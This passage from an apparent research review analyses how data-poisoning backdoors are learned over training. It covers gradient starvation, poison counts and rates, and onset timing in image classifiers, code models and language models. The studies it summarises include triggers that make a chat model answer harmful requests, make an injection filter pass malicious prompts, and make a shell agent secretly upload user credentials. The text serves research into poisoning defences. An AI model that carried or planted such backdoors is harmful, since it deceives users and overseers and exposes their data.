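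They also strengthen the push towards the trigger, but only slightly. With cross-entropy, the push on the score of the given label is $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability the network assigns to that label. In an untrained network with ten classes, $q$ is about 0.1, so the push is about 0.9. Once the network recognises stop signs, $q$ for the false label might fall to 0.01, which raises the push to 0.99.

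In a clean-label attack, the same formula puts the attacker at a disadvantage because the content supports the given label. Once the network recognises the content, $q$ might be 0.99 and the push only 0.01, a ninetieth of its initial value. Nearly all of the push to learn the trigger can therefore disappear before the trigger has had any effect. Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this gradient starvation.

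They worked through a case that closely resembles a clean-label backdoor. All samples of a class contain one feature, and a share $\lambda$ of them also contain a second. Neither occurs outside the class. Here the first feature can stand for the natural content of the target class, the second for the trigger, and $\lambda$ for the poisoned share of that class. If training stops when the network reaches confidence $1-\delta$ on the class, its confidence on a sample with only the second feature is at most

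$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}$$

For a final confidence of 99%, the limit is 91% when half the class carries the second feature, 61% when a tenth does, and 51% when a hundredth does, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A backdoor needs more than this, because the trigger has to outweigh the content of an image from another class. Suppose that content contributes a score of $-4.6$, which corresponds to 99% confidence in the other class. With a tenth of the target class poisoned, the trigger adds at most 0.46, and if the two scores add, the probability of the target class rises from 1% to 1.6%.

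In this model, the trigger's score provably never exceeds $\lambda$ times that of the content, however long training continues, so the backdoor never becomes active. The model assumes that all images of the class share one perfectly reliable natural feature, so it exaggerates the effect for real photographs, some of which are hard to recognise.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives the term a general definition. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the network's final response to feature 2:

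$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Here $s_1$ is the strength of feature 1 and $z_2^*$ is the response to feature 2 at the end of training. The paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, when two features occur together in samples and feature 1 is the stronger. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks, whose output is almost linear in their weights. In a small experiment, shifting the data slightly made one coordinate enough to separate two classes, and a network with 500 hidden units used only that coordinate. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding several standard forms of regularisation did not make it use both.

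Attackers can avoid starvation by altering the poisoned images so that their content is harder to learn from, as Turner and colleagues did. With just 75 of these altered images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half the classes.

They also measured the loss on poisoned images throughout training, with the trigger and with it removed. The loss with the trigger was about as low as on clean images, and often much lower, but without the trigger it stayed high to the end. The network evidently relied on the trigger throughout, although these curves don't show when the backdoor began to work on new images. Adding a little random noise under the trigger made the attack stronger, but heavy noise made it ineffective, probably because the network then learned to use the trigger only when the image had no other usable content.

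Starvation can also help the attacker. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every image of the target class, the network stopped recognising that class without it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues produced the same effect by brightening all the dog pictures in a dataset and darkening all the cat pictures. Their network scored 100% on the altered pictures and 43.2% on the originals. Ordinary validation would reveal the problem in both cases, so an attacker has a reason to poison only part of a class. *Checkerboard* (2026) argues that because a fixed clean-label trigger competes with the natural content, it has to shift the network's features in a distinctive and consistent way.

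### Backdoor learning curves

The illustration makes poisoning rate and amplitude the main influences on learning speed. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, tested both, along with the complexity of the model. Despite the name, their curves do not run over training time. They multiply the loss on the poisoned samples by a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and find the best parameters for each value:

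$$w^*(\beta) = \arg\min_w\; L(\text{clean}, w) + \beta\,L(\text{poisoned}, w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The last term is regularisation, which penalises complex solutions, and $\lambda$ now stands for its strength. The backdoor learning curve shows the loss on triggered test samples as $\beta$ rises. Its slope at the start, rescaled to lie between $-1$ and 1, is

$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta}\right|_{\beta=0}\right)$$

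A value near 1 means that the loss falls steeply as soon as the poisoned samples carry any weight. Halving $\beta$ has the same effect on the total loss as halving the weight of every poisoned sample, so the curve shows how a model responds to the amount of poison.

For simple classifiers on two-class problems, the curve fell faster with more poison (1%, 10% or 20%), a larger or more visible trigger, and weaker regularisation. Loss on clean test samples hardly changed for sufficiently flexible models. In some settings, clean accuracy was high but the backdoor did not work. These classifiers are convex models with a single best solution, and in those settings the backdoor fails at that solution, so further training can't produce it.

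Weight decay has a similar effect in the illustration. With a penalty of strength $\kappa$ on both weights, the trigger's equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = 2v\,\big[pm(1-v)-\kappa\big]$$

The network learns the trigger only if $pm$ is greater than $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.05$, a clean feature of strength 1 reaches 95% of its full effect. A trigger with $m=1$ reaches 50% of its full effect at a poisoning rate of 10%, but never develops at 1%.

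Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained neural networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on ten classes of photographs. They estimated the slope by comparing $\beta = 0$ with $\beta = 0.01$. The arctangent squeezes large values together, so the table also gives the slope before rescaling, calculated here from the rounded values of $\theta$.

| Poisoning rate | Epochs | Model | $\theta$ | Slope before rescaling | Trigger works (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
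|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | ResNet18 | 0.9955 | −140 | 41.6 | 95.9 |
| 5% | 10 | ResNet50 | 0.9965 | −180 | 72.0 | 97.8 |
| 5% | 50 | ResNet18 | 0.9986 | −450 | 52.6 | 97.4 |
| 5% | 50 | ResNet50 | 0.9992 | −800 | 80.7 | 98.8 |
| 15% | 10 | ResNet18 | 0.9955 | −140 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| 15% | 10 | ResNet50 | 0.9966 | −190 | 94.4 | 98.3 |
| 15% | 50 | ResNet18 | 0.9987 | −490 | 88.9 | 97.2 |
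| 15% | 50 | ResNet50 | 0.9992 | −800 | 95.1 | 98.9 |

More poison, more epochs and a larger network all made the trigger more effective, but the slope is a poor guide to the size of the effect. For ResNet18 after ten epochs, tripling the poison raised the trigger's success from 42% to 88% without changing the slope. Training for 50 epochs with the original amount of poison tripled the slope but raised success only from 42% to 53%.

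The same figures are evidence against the illustration. If only the number of encounters with poisoned samples mattered, 50 epochs at 5% should have had more effect than ten epochs at 15%, but they had much less. One plausible reason is that the network had already fitted the poisoned samples, partly by memorising them, so seeing them again taught it little about the trigger, though new ones would still have helped.

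Architecture can also matter when the data are identical. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* compares the gradients in a network's shortcut branch with those in its main branch. The gradients started out equally large. Over the next six epochs, the shortcut branch's gradients on poisoned samples grew far larger than the main branch's for all eight attacks, while on clean samples the two stayed equal.

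### Trigger strength and the spread of clean data

In the illustration, poisoning rate and amplitude are interchangeable, since halving one and doubling the other leaves $pm$ the same. Other work suggests that amplitude often matters more. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored image models from pretrained ones and found that the size of the trigger influenced the final attack success rate more than the poisoning rate did.

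*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives the trigger's effect exactly for a simplified model. When the poison does not create a trigger detector inside the network, the trigger's contribution grows with the poisoning rate times the square of the trigger's amplitude. When it does, the contribution grows with the fourth power of the amplitude. Doubling the amplitude would let the attacker use a quarter of the poison in the first case and a sixteenth in the second. In one calculated example, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 50% at about a tenth of the poisoning rate otherwise needed if the network formed a detector, and clean accuracy stayed at about 93% either way.

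A third influence is the clean data. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, studied a dirty-label attack that shifts an input by a fixed vector $\eta$, the trigger, in a share $\rho$ of the data. They call the attack successful if the poisoned model's errors on clean and on triggered inputs shrink as fast with more data as a clean model's errors do. Success depends on the poisoning rate, on the length and direction of $\eta$, and on the distribution of the clean data. Their upper limit for the expected loss on triggered inputs is

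$$r_{\text{triggered}} \le \frac{r_{\text{mixed}}}{\rho} + C\left(\frac{h}{\rho}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $r_{\text{mixed}}$ is the expected loss on the poisoned mixture, and $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the loss function. The quantity $h$ is the probability that a clean input lies further than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the first term is 100 times the loss on the mixture, so a model can do well on its training distribution and still have a weak backdoor. $h$ is smaller when the trigger is longer or when clean inputs vary little along its direction.

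In a test on handwritten digits with 5% poisoning, increasing the pixel value of a small patch from 1 to 30 (out of 255) raised the share of triggered inputs that received the attacker's label from 72% to 99%. On CIFAR-10, the share rose from 51% to 99%. The digits are a better test of how a faint trigger performs, because a patch with a pixel value of 1 is barely visible in their black corners but appears as a black square on a colour photograph.

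For clean data with a normal distribution, the squared length of a successful trigger has to grow with the logarithm of the number of training samples. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds. A small change to the illustration shows why. Suppose clean variation adds random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ along the trigger's direction. The trigger's final effect is then

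$$v_{\text{final}} = \frac{pm^2}{pm^2+\sigma^2}$$

With $p = 10\%$, $m = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, this is one half. With no noise it is 1, however faint the trigger. But Wang and colleagues analyse only the finished model, not how long it takes to train, and a network learns a faint trigger slowly. In the noise-free case with $m = 0.1$ and a poisoning rate of 10%, the network needs 345τ to reach half strength, about a hundred times as long as for a clean feature of strength 1. If training stops before then, the model has no working backdoor, even though longer training on the same data would have produced one.

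## How poison count, poisoning rate and number of epochs affect timing

The trigger appears more often during training if the attacker poisons more samples or the trainer runs more epochs. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied both while fine-tuning three pretrained models (CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART) to write short descriptions of Java functions. They used 10,000 functions and trained for up to ten epochs.

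With the fixed trigger, each poisoned function contained the same extra line of code, which never runs because its condition, 1 < 0, is false. The attack succeeded only if the model wrote the attacker's exact sentence about loading training data safely from disk. The experiments also used a "grammar" trigger, which varies parts of the line at random, and triggers that a language model wrote separately for each function.

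More poison brought the backdoor forward:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned functions | ASR by epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5 | CodeT5 and PLBART: below 0.01% on average in epochs 1 to 3, then a marked rise |
| 0.1% | 10 | Levels off soon after epoch 4 in most cases |
| 5% | 500 | Above 99% in epoch 1 |

With five poisoned functions, CodeT5 and PLBART had therefore been trained on the trigger 15 times and still barely responded to it. The lag is unknown because Wang and colleagues don't report the quality of ordinary summaries for each epoch. They stopped training at ten epochs because quality hardly improved after that, so the summaries may still have been improving when the trigger began to work.

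At 0.05% poisoning, the ASR of CodeT5+ with the fixed trigger was over 90% at epoch 4 but fell steadily to about 25% by epoch 10. CodeT5 with the grammar trigger also declined, from epoch 7 onwards. Wang and colleagues think the likely cause is overfitting: with only five poisoned functions, the model eventually memorises them whole instead of relying on the trigger, so it fails to recognise the trigger in new code. By the 90% standard, the CodeT5+ backdoor became active at epoch 4, but testing only the finished model would have made the attack look weak.

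With the full ten epochs of training, increasing the number of poisoned functions from three to nine raised ASR from zero to over 80% for every combination of model and trigger except one.

Increasing the batch size from one function to 32 also lowered the average ASR, from over 80% to under 5% at 0.1% poisoning. Wang and colleagues argue that clean functions in a larger batch dilute a poisoned function's effect on the update. But larger batches also mean fewer steps, about 3,100 in ten epochs instead of 100,000. Ordinary summaries got worse too, with PLBART's quality score falling from about 18 to 2.7. For some of these models, training may have ended before the backdoor became active.

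### Onset in language-model pretraining

An October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues followed the gibberish backdoor through pretraining in 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best use of a given computing budget. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained three models with different random seeds for each number of poisoned documents.

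All the models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended up with a working backdoor, and none trained with 100 did. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the points at which the trigger's effect began to rise. The last column below is calculated from those figures.

| Poisoned documents | Model size | Share of training completed at the start of the rise | Poisoned documents seen by then |
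|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | All four | 20–25% | 100–125 |
| 250 | 2 billion | 45% | 113 |
| 250 | 7 and 13 billion | 55–60% | 138–150 |
| 250 | 600 million | 75% | 188 |
| 100 | All four | No rise | – |

Doubling the number of poisoned documents roughly halved the time to onset. The amount of clean text made little difference. With 500 poisoned documents, the largest model had read about 50 to 65 billion tokens when the rise began, and the smallest only about 2.5 to 3 billion. Models trained on half or twice the usual amount of text also responded after about the same number of poisoned documents as others of their size. This agrees with the learning-time formula in the previous section. However, when the total was 250, the smallest model needed more poisoned documents than the others.

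The runs with 100 poisoned documents show that 100 are too few for a single pass, but not whether a second pass over the same documents would have been enough. The other models began to respond only after they had seen at least 100, so these runs ended at about the point where the response would have started to rise.

The perplexity gap can be misleading early in training. In the 600-million-parameter runs, text after the trigger started with a perplexity of about 200 to 350, compared with 25 to 50 for ordinary prompts. It then fell to between 50 and 100 before the rise caused by the backdoor began. A barely trained model probably writes incoherently after any unfamiliar phrase. Defining onset as the first time the gap exceeds 50 would therefore place it at the start of these runs, long before the model had learned the backdoor.

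These runs have no clear lag either, because a language model's loss normally keeps falling until the end of pretraining. But with 250 poisoned documents, all four model sizes would have passed a test for the backdoor 40% of the way through training.

### Poisoned samples or poisoned steps

To test how the arrangement of poisoned samples affects learning, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published checkpoint halfway through its original training. They planted the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. Across runs, they varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

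At a given density of poisoned samples within each poisoned batch, the attack success rate depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, regardless of how far apart the poisoned batches were. At higher densities, the model needed more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and that extra poisoned samples within one step add little.

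A batch in these runs held 1,024 samples. If the model needed a hypothetical five poisoned steps, it would use about 2,560 poisoned samples with 50% of each batch poisoned, but only about 510 with 10%. In the experiments, denser batches slightly reduced the number of steps needed. The researchers leave the hypothesis for further work. They expect it to matter little in practice, because a real attacker's samples would rarely land in the same batch.

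They also took checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned samples. With the same learning rate, all three had a high ASR after four batches, so the amount of earlier training on clean text made no clear difference. Those four batches contained 4,096 samples, many times more than the number of documents that was enough for the gibberish backdoor, but the gibberish backdoor needed poison in far more than four steps. The number of samples and the number of steps needed therefore both depend on the backdoor and the training set-up.

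### Thresholds at the end of fine-tuning

Most fine-tuning studies measure ASR only after training ends. They train many models for the same number of steps or epochs, each with a different amount of poison. This gives a threshold, the smallest poison count that produces a working backdoor by the end of training. A model below the threshold might never learn the trigger, or it might just need more training.

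Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They trained for one epoch on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples, with the poison mixed in at random. ASR again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. An automated search for a formula gave

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the poison count. By this formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. A hundred times as much data would thus require only three or four more poisoned samples.

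These formulas are rough, and the researchers warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model they fine-tuned to switch to German, they fitted a similar formula. It predicts the 80% level at 32 to 37 poisoned samples, but the actual runs passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90. That range was about the same for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, which is better evidence than the formula.

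The learning rate changed the number of poisoned samples needed more than the size of the dataset did. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate sixteenfold for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed for an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% fell from 90 to 20.

Lelle (2026) measured a threshold almost sample by sample in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, the adapter. Lelle trained adapters that turn a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a filter for prompt injections, texts meant to override a language model's instructions. The trigger, a reference to a technical standard, made the filter label a malicious prompt as harmless. Lelle trained each adapter for 200 steps on 546 clean examples plus the poisoned ones.

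| Poisoned examples | ASR (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (one run) | 1.7 | – | 96.6 |
| 15 | 31.1 | 8.6 | 94.5 |
| 19 | 56.1 | 5.5 | 95.4 |
| 22 | 68.9 | 21.7 | 96.8 |
| 23 | 91.7 | 2.4 | 95.7 |
| 25 (one run) | 100.0 | – | 95.7 |

Clean accuracy does not show the change. Between 18 and 22 poisoned examples, the attack success rate varied widely across seeds. Lelle attributes this to the choice of examples, since some sets of 22 produced an effective backdoor and others did not. But the seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so any of the three could explain the variation.

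The threshold depended on the model and the adapter. Five poisoned examples gave an ASR of 58% in a model with 7 billion parameters, but 0% in the smaller model. With 25 examples in the smaller model, the ASR was only 53% when the adapter had half the usual rank, and so half as many weights. The ASR was 79% with a different trigger, made of common words.

None of these figures is an onset time. At 16 examples per step, 200 steps are between five and six epochs, so a threshold of 23 means the model learned the trigger from 23 poisoned examples in that time. The low-rank adapter might have reached 100% with more steps instead of more poisoned examples.

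In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the backdoor triggers an action. An agent that runs shell commands for a user behaves normally until the date in its instructions reaches 2026. From then on, it adds a command that uploads the user's credentials, without mentioning it in its reply. To measure how much poison this takes, the researchers trained 161 adapters for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for two epochs each. They used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones.

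They counted a backdoor as installed if its ASR was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples differed only in their seeds, and their final training losses lay within 0.007 of each other:

| Final training loss | ASR (%) |
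|---|---|
| 0.2743 | 99.7 |
| 0.2763 | 88.6 |
| 0.2767 | 99.6 |
| 0.2809 | 23.1 |

The run with the weakest backdoor had the highest loss, but the difference of 0.007 is too small for a trainer to treat as meaningful. By the 90% rule, two of the four runs failed, one by less than two percentage points. With four seeds, two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 93%, so Pallakonda and colleagues give no probability of success for individual combinations.

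### Clean training after the poison

A threshold measured at the end of training can also miss a backdoor that was active earlier and then faded. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues stopped adding poison when ASR was near 100% and continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had arranged the poison. One arrangement lost ASR faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three arrangements, so they don't claim a general rule.

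In another run, the checkpoint from step 142,000 was trained on five poisoned batches and then finished its original training on clean text. The attack success rate (ASR) fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took more steps than the last. During poisoning, the model also began to switch language after phrases that only resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing this during clean training, which made the remaining backdoor more precise and harder to notice.

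In fine-tuning, clean data had a stronger effect. The Llama model's ASR fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean samples, however many poisoned samples it had seen earlier. Training directly against the attacker's output lowered ASR much faster. After 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the ASR of the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo was below 30%. Similar training in Pythia brought the ASR close to zero.

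How well a backdoor works depends partly on when the model sees the poison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with all the poison at the start, all at the end, or mixed throughout. Mixing worked best. Poison at the start had mostly lost its effect by the end of fine-tuning, while poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 poisoned samples.

With only 20 poisoned samples, the model unexpectedly kept some of the backdoor when they came first but learned none of it when they came last. It was also harder to poison at the end after 10,000 clean samples than after 1,000. The researchers have no good explanation, but they suspect that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to where the backdoor is harder to learn. In the Pythia result, by contrast, earlier clean training made no clear difference.

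### Poison count or poisoning rate

The pretraining runs support poison count over poisoning rate most clearly, because the amount of clean text varied more than twentyfold while the onset stayed at a similar number of poisoned documents. Pallakonda and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their agent. Their best evidence is that 750 poisoned examples were the minimum even when they made up 49% of the data. They also grouped all 161 runs by poisoned share:

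| Poisoned share | Runs with an installed backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

Success rises with the share except for one dip, from 46% to 35%, which could be chance because the group at 35% has only 17 runs. Their claim that this shows no steady trend is therefore too strong. Runs with a larger share also tended to have a larger count, so the table can't separate the effects of the two.

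More benign data also meant more training steps, because every run lasted two epochs. With 750 poisoned examples and batches of 32, training took about 97 steps with the fewest benign examples and about 246 with the most. If separate gradient steps matter, as Souly and colleagues suggest, the extra benign data may have helped the backdoor by spreading the poisoned examples over more steps. This could hide any weakening of the backdoor by dilution.

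For the code summarisers, both the number of poisoned functions and the amount of clean data mattered. A poisoning rate of 0.01% had no effect when it meant one function in 10,000, but it gave CodeT5 and CodeT5+ a working backdoor when it meant 20 in 200,000. With 20 poisoned functions in 100,000 to 300,000, the fixed trigger had an ASR above 70% on CodeT5 and above 60% on CodeT5+. With 20 in the full dataset of 454,451, its ASR fell to between 2% and 3% on both models. The highest ASR with 20 poisoned functions in the full dataset was 14%, for the grammar trigger on CodeT5, although Wang and colleagues describe that number of samples as enough for a successful backdoor. Twenty poisoned functions had no effect on PLBART at any of the larger dataset sizes they tried.

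*Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that doubling the number of poisoned samples at the same poisoning rate did not make its attack more effective. The attack uses slightly biased answers to try to give a model a favourable attitude to a subject, which in this experiment was Catholicism. It was as effective on Gemma-3, an open model from Google, with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The paper contrasts this with the constant count found by Souly and colleagues.

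One proposed explanation is that clean data opposes a broad change in behaviour but not a response to a rare trigger. Suppose a model has trained until it reproduces the proportions in its data, with $N$ poisoned and $B$ clean samples. If the poison has no trigger, clean and poisoned samples give competing answers to the same kind of prompt, and the chance of the attacker's behaviour is

$$P(\text{attacker's behaviour}) = \frac{N}{N+B}$$

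This is 40% for both *Phantom Transfer* datasets. With a rare trigger, none of the clean samples contain the trigger, so every triggered prompt in the data has the attacker's answer. The chance is then $N/N$, or 100%, for any amount of clean data. In that case, the poison count affects how soon the model learns the response, but the poisoning rate does not affect how often the model gives it to triggered prompts once training has converged.

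The agent experiments fit this explanation well. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the benign ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors produced the malicious command on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When the poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The balance between poisoned and benign data thus strongly affected behaviour without the trigger, where the two kinds of example compete.

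The code summariser results also provide some support. The fixed trigger consisted of ordinary programming words, the rarest of which appeared in 1% of the functions, so clean data could weaken the trigger's link with the attacker's sentence. ASR tended to be higher when Wang and colleagues put rarer words into the trigger, although the correlation was weak for two of the three models. ASR was also above average in 17 of the 18 runs that used words and symbols absent from the training data.

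*Phantom Transfer* includes a more ambiguous comparison. Its strongest poison consisted of answers to open-ended prompts. Mixing in weakly poisoned answers to narrow questions, such as arithmetic, produced a much stronger effect than mixing in clean answers to the same kind of question. The clean answers may have counteracted the bias, or the weak poison may have added to it.

The explanation does not account for why earlier clean fine-tuning made the Llama model harder to poison with a rare trigger. It also describes a model that has fully fitted its data, so it can't be used to predict what happens in a run that stops early.

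### Can repeated passes replace more samples?

If every encounter with a poisoned sample counted equally, 100 samples seen ten times would work as well as 1,000 seen once. The thresholds can be converted into encounters by multiplying the number of samples by the number of passes:

| Study | Attacker's output | Poisoned samples needed | Passes | Encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Fixed sentence | At most 9 in most cases (ASR over 80%) | 10 | Up to 90 |
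| Lelle | One-word label | 23 (ASR over 90%) | 5.6 | About 130 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Answer in German | 50–90 (ASR over 80%) | 1 | 50–90 |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | Between 100 and 250 | 1 | 100–250 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden upload command | About 1,000 (ASR at least 90%) | 2 | About 2,000 |

The first four results are surprisingly close together, but this may be a coincidence because the models, learning rates and definitions of success differ so much. The agent needed far more encounters, perhaps because it had to write a long, exact command alongside its normal work and recognise a trigger that was only a change of year.

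Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and they suggest that repeating poisoned samples is less effective than adding new ones. With the fixed trigger, CodeT5+ had an ASR of over 90% after seeing five poisoned functions four times each (20 encounters). Seeing three poisoned functions ten times each (30 encounters) had no effect.

The contrast is just as large at 50 encounters. Ten poisoned functions over five epochs gave an ASR near its final level in most cases, usually above 80%. With five functions over ten epochs, CodeT5+ had an ASR of about 25%, after earlier being above 90%. In the image classifiers of Cinà and colleagues, tripling the amount of poison also raised ASR much more than training for five times as many epochs.

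Repeating the same poisoned samples still has its own effect. CodeT5 and PLBART did not respond to the trigger during the first three epochs of training on five poisoned functions, but began to respond after more passes over the same five. An experiment covered later also used few samples and many passes, with ten poisoned samples over 16 epochs for a model training on its own outputs. The code summarisation results suggest that further passes help the backdoor until the model begins to memorise whole samples, which happens sooner when there are fewer of them.

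It is unclear how far this holds elsewhere, because most of these studies fix the length of training and vary only the poison. In the agent experiments, training on 150 poisoned examples for ten epochs would have given the same 1,500 encounters as training on 750 for two, but Pallakonda and colleagues did not try this. Such a test would also need to control the learning rate. They lowered it gradually until the end of each run, so it would have been much higher in the second epoch of a ten-epoch run than in the second epoch of a two-epoch run, and that alone could make the backdoor appear earlier.

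## Why attack success can jump while the training loss falls smoothly

Four of the *SilentCall* runs ended with almost the same training loss but attack success rates (ASRs) between 23% and 99.7%. Within a single run, the loss can fall smoothly while the ASR stays near zero for a long time and then rises within a few checkpoints.

One explanation is that an input counts toward ASR only once the trigger outweighs everything else in it, so a gradual change in the network can look sudden. The other is that the network has begun to compute its answers in a new way, and both can be true of the same run.

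### A threshold for every input

The margin of an input is the gap between the network's score for its preferred output and its score for the attacker's output. Let $M(x)$ be the margin of input $x$ without the trigger, and let the push $P(x)$ be the amount by which the trigger narrows that gap. If no third output gets in the way, the attack succeeds when the push is larger than the margin:

$$\text{ASR} = \text{share of test inputs with } P(x) > M(x)$$

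*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same formula for any test with a pass mark and notes that the pass rate can jump while the underlying score changes smoothly.

The following figures are illustrative, not measured. Suppose margins are normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and the trigger shifts every input's margin by the same amount. For the last two columns, suppose also that only two outputs have non-negligible probability.

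| Push | ASR (%) | Average probability of the attacker's output (%) | Average loss on the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 2.18 |
| 4 | 16 | 30 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 84 | 70 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 98 | 84 | 0.18 |

At a push of 3, the attacker has most of the push needed, but the ASR is only 2%. If the poisoned training samples behave like these test inputs and make up 1% of the data, the rise from 2% to 98% lowers the average training loss by just 0.02.

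The trigger's push already grows along an S-shaped curve, and the threshold also makes the rise in ASR steeper. In the earlier learning-time calculation, a trigger of amplitude 1 in 10% of the data reached half its strength after 35τ. If its full push is 10, the push takes about 22τ to grow from 1 to 9, but the ASR climbs from 10% to 90% in about 5τ, between 32τ and 37τ.

Language models have a threshold of this kind when they always write the most probable token. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) fine-tuned five models on ten sentences in which the correct next word had a close rival, such as "shame" and "guilt". The loss often fell steadily while the correct word never became more probable than its rival. This can happen because cross-entropy depends on the correct word's probability, not on its rank. If that probability rises from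 5% to 40%, the loss falls from 3.0 to 0.9, but the model still writes the rival if the rival's probability is 45%.

In Prakash and Dontabhaktuni's simplified equation, the score gap between the two words grows at a rate proportional to $1-G$, where $G$ is the similarity of the words' vectors. A pair with a similarity of 0.85 builds its gap at 15% of the full rate, and a pair with a similarity of 0.30 at 70%. A backdoor whose output closely resembles the normal one might therefore take longer to show, although they did not test backdoors.

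Prakash and Dontabhaktuni also saw a metric based on these probabilities jump within a single training step. The jumps still occurred under LoRA, which left the word vectors unchanged, so they attribute the jumps entirely to the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The LoRA result does not justify that conclusion, because LoRA still changes the layers that produce the scores. It rules out a shift in the word vectors as the cause, but not a change elsewhere in the network.

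### Why margins can keep growing

Clean accuracy depends only on whether each input's margin is above zero. In the illustration, an average margin of 3 already gives 99.9% accuracy, so raising the margin to 5 adds almost nothing. But the same increase raises the push needed for a 50% attack success rate from 3 to 5.

Cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger margins after the network has classified every training sample correctly. For a sample with a large margin $M$, the loss is about $e^{-M}$, and so is its slope. If training raises the margin in proportion to that slope, then

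$$\frac{dM}{dt} = c\,e^{-M}, \qquad M(t) = \ln\!\left(e^{M(0)} + ct\right)$$

where $c$ sets the speed. Once $ct$ is large, the margin grows by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in training time.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on separable data slowly approaches the direction with the largest possible margin. This continues after the training error reaches zero, even if the validation loss is rising. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) extends the analysis to a class of deep networks, using a normalised margin that corrects for the overall size of the weights. In one experiment, the normalised margin after 10,000 epochs was about 0.00018 with ordinary training and about 0.0012 with a schedule that raised the learning rate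 as the loss fell.

Growing margins could delay onset. Suppose the average margin is 5 at epoch 10 and then grows as $5 + \ln(t/10)$, while the push grows by 0.1 per epoch. The ASR would then reach 90% at about epoch 84, compared with about epoch 63 if margins stayed at 5. Clean accuracy is essentially 100% throughout.

The delay disappears if the trigger's push grows in proportion to the margins. For example, doubling all of a network's scores doubles both the push and the margins, so every input keeps its predicted class. Margins delay the backdoor only when the network's clean features strengthen faster than its response to the trigger. Neither theoretical paper includes a trigger, so they support the claim that margins grow but don't establish how long any delay lasts.

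### Are sudden abilities an effect of the metric?

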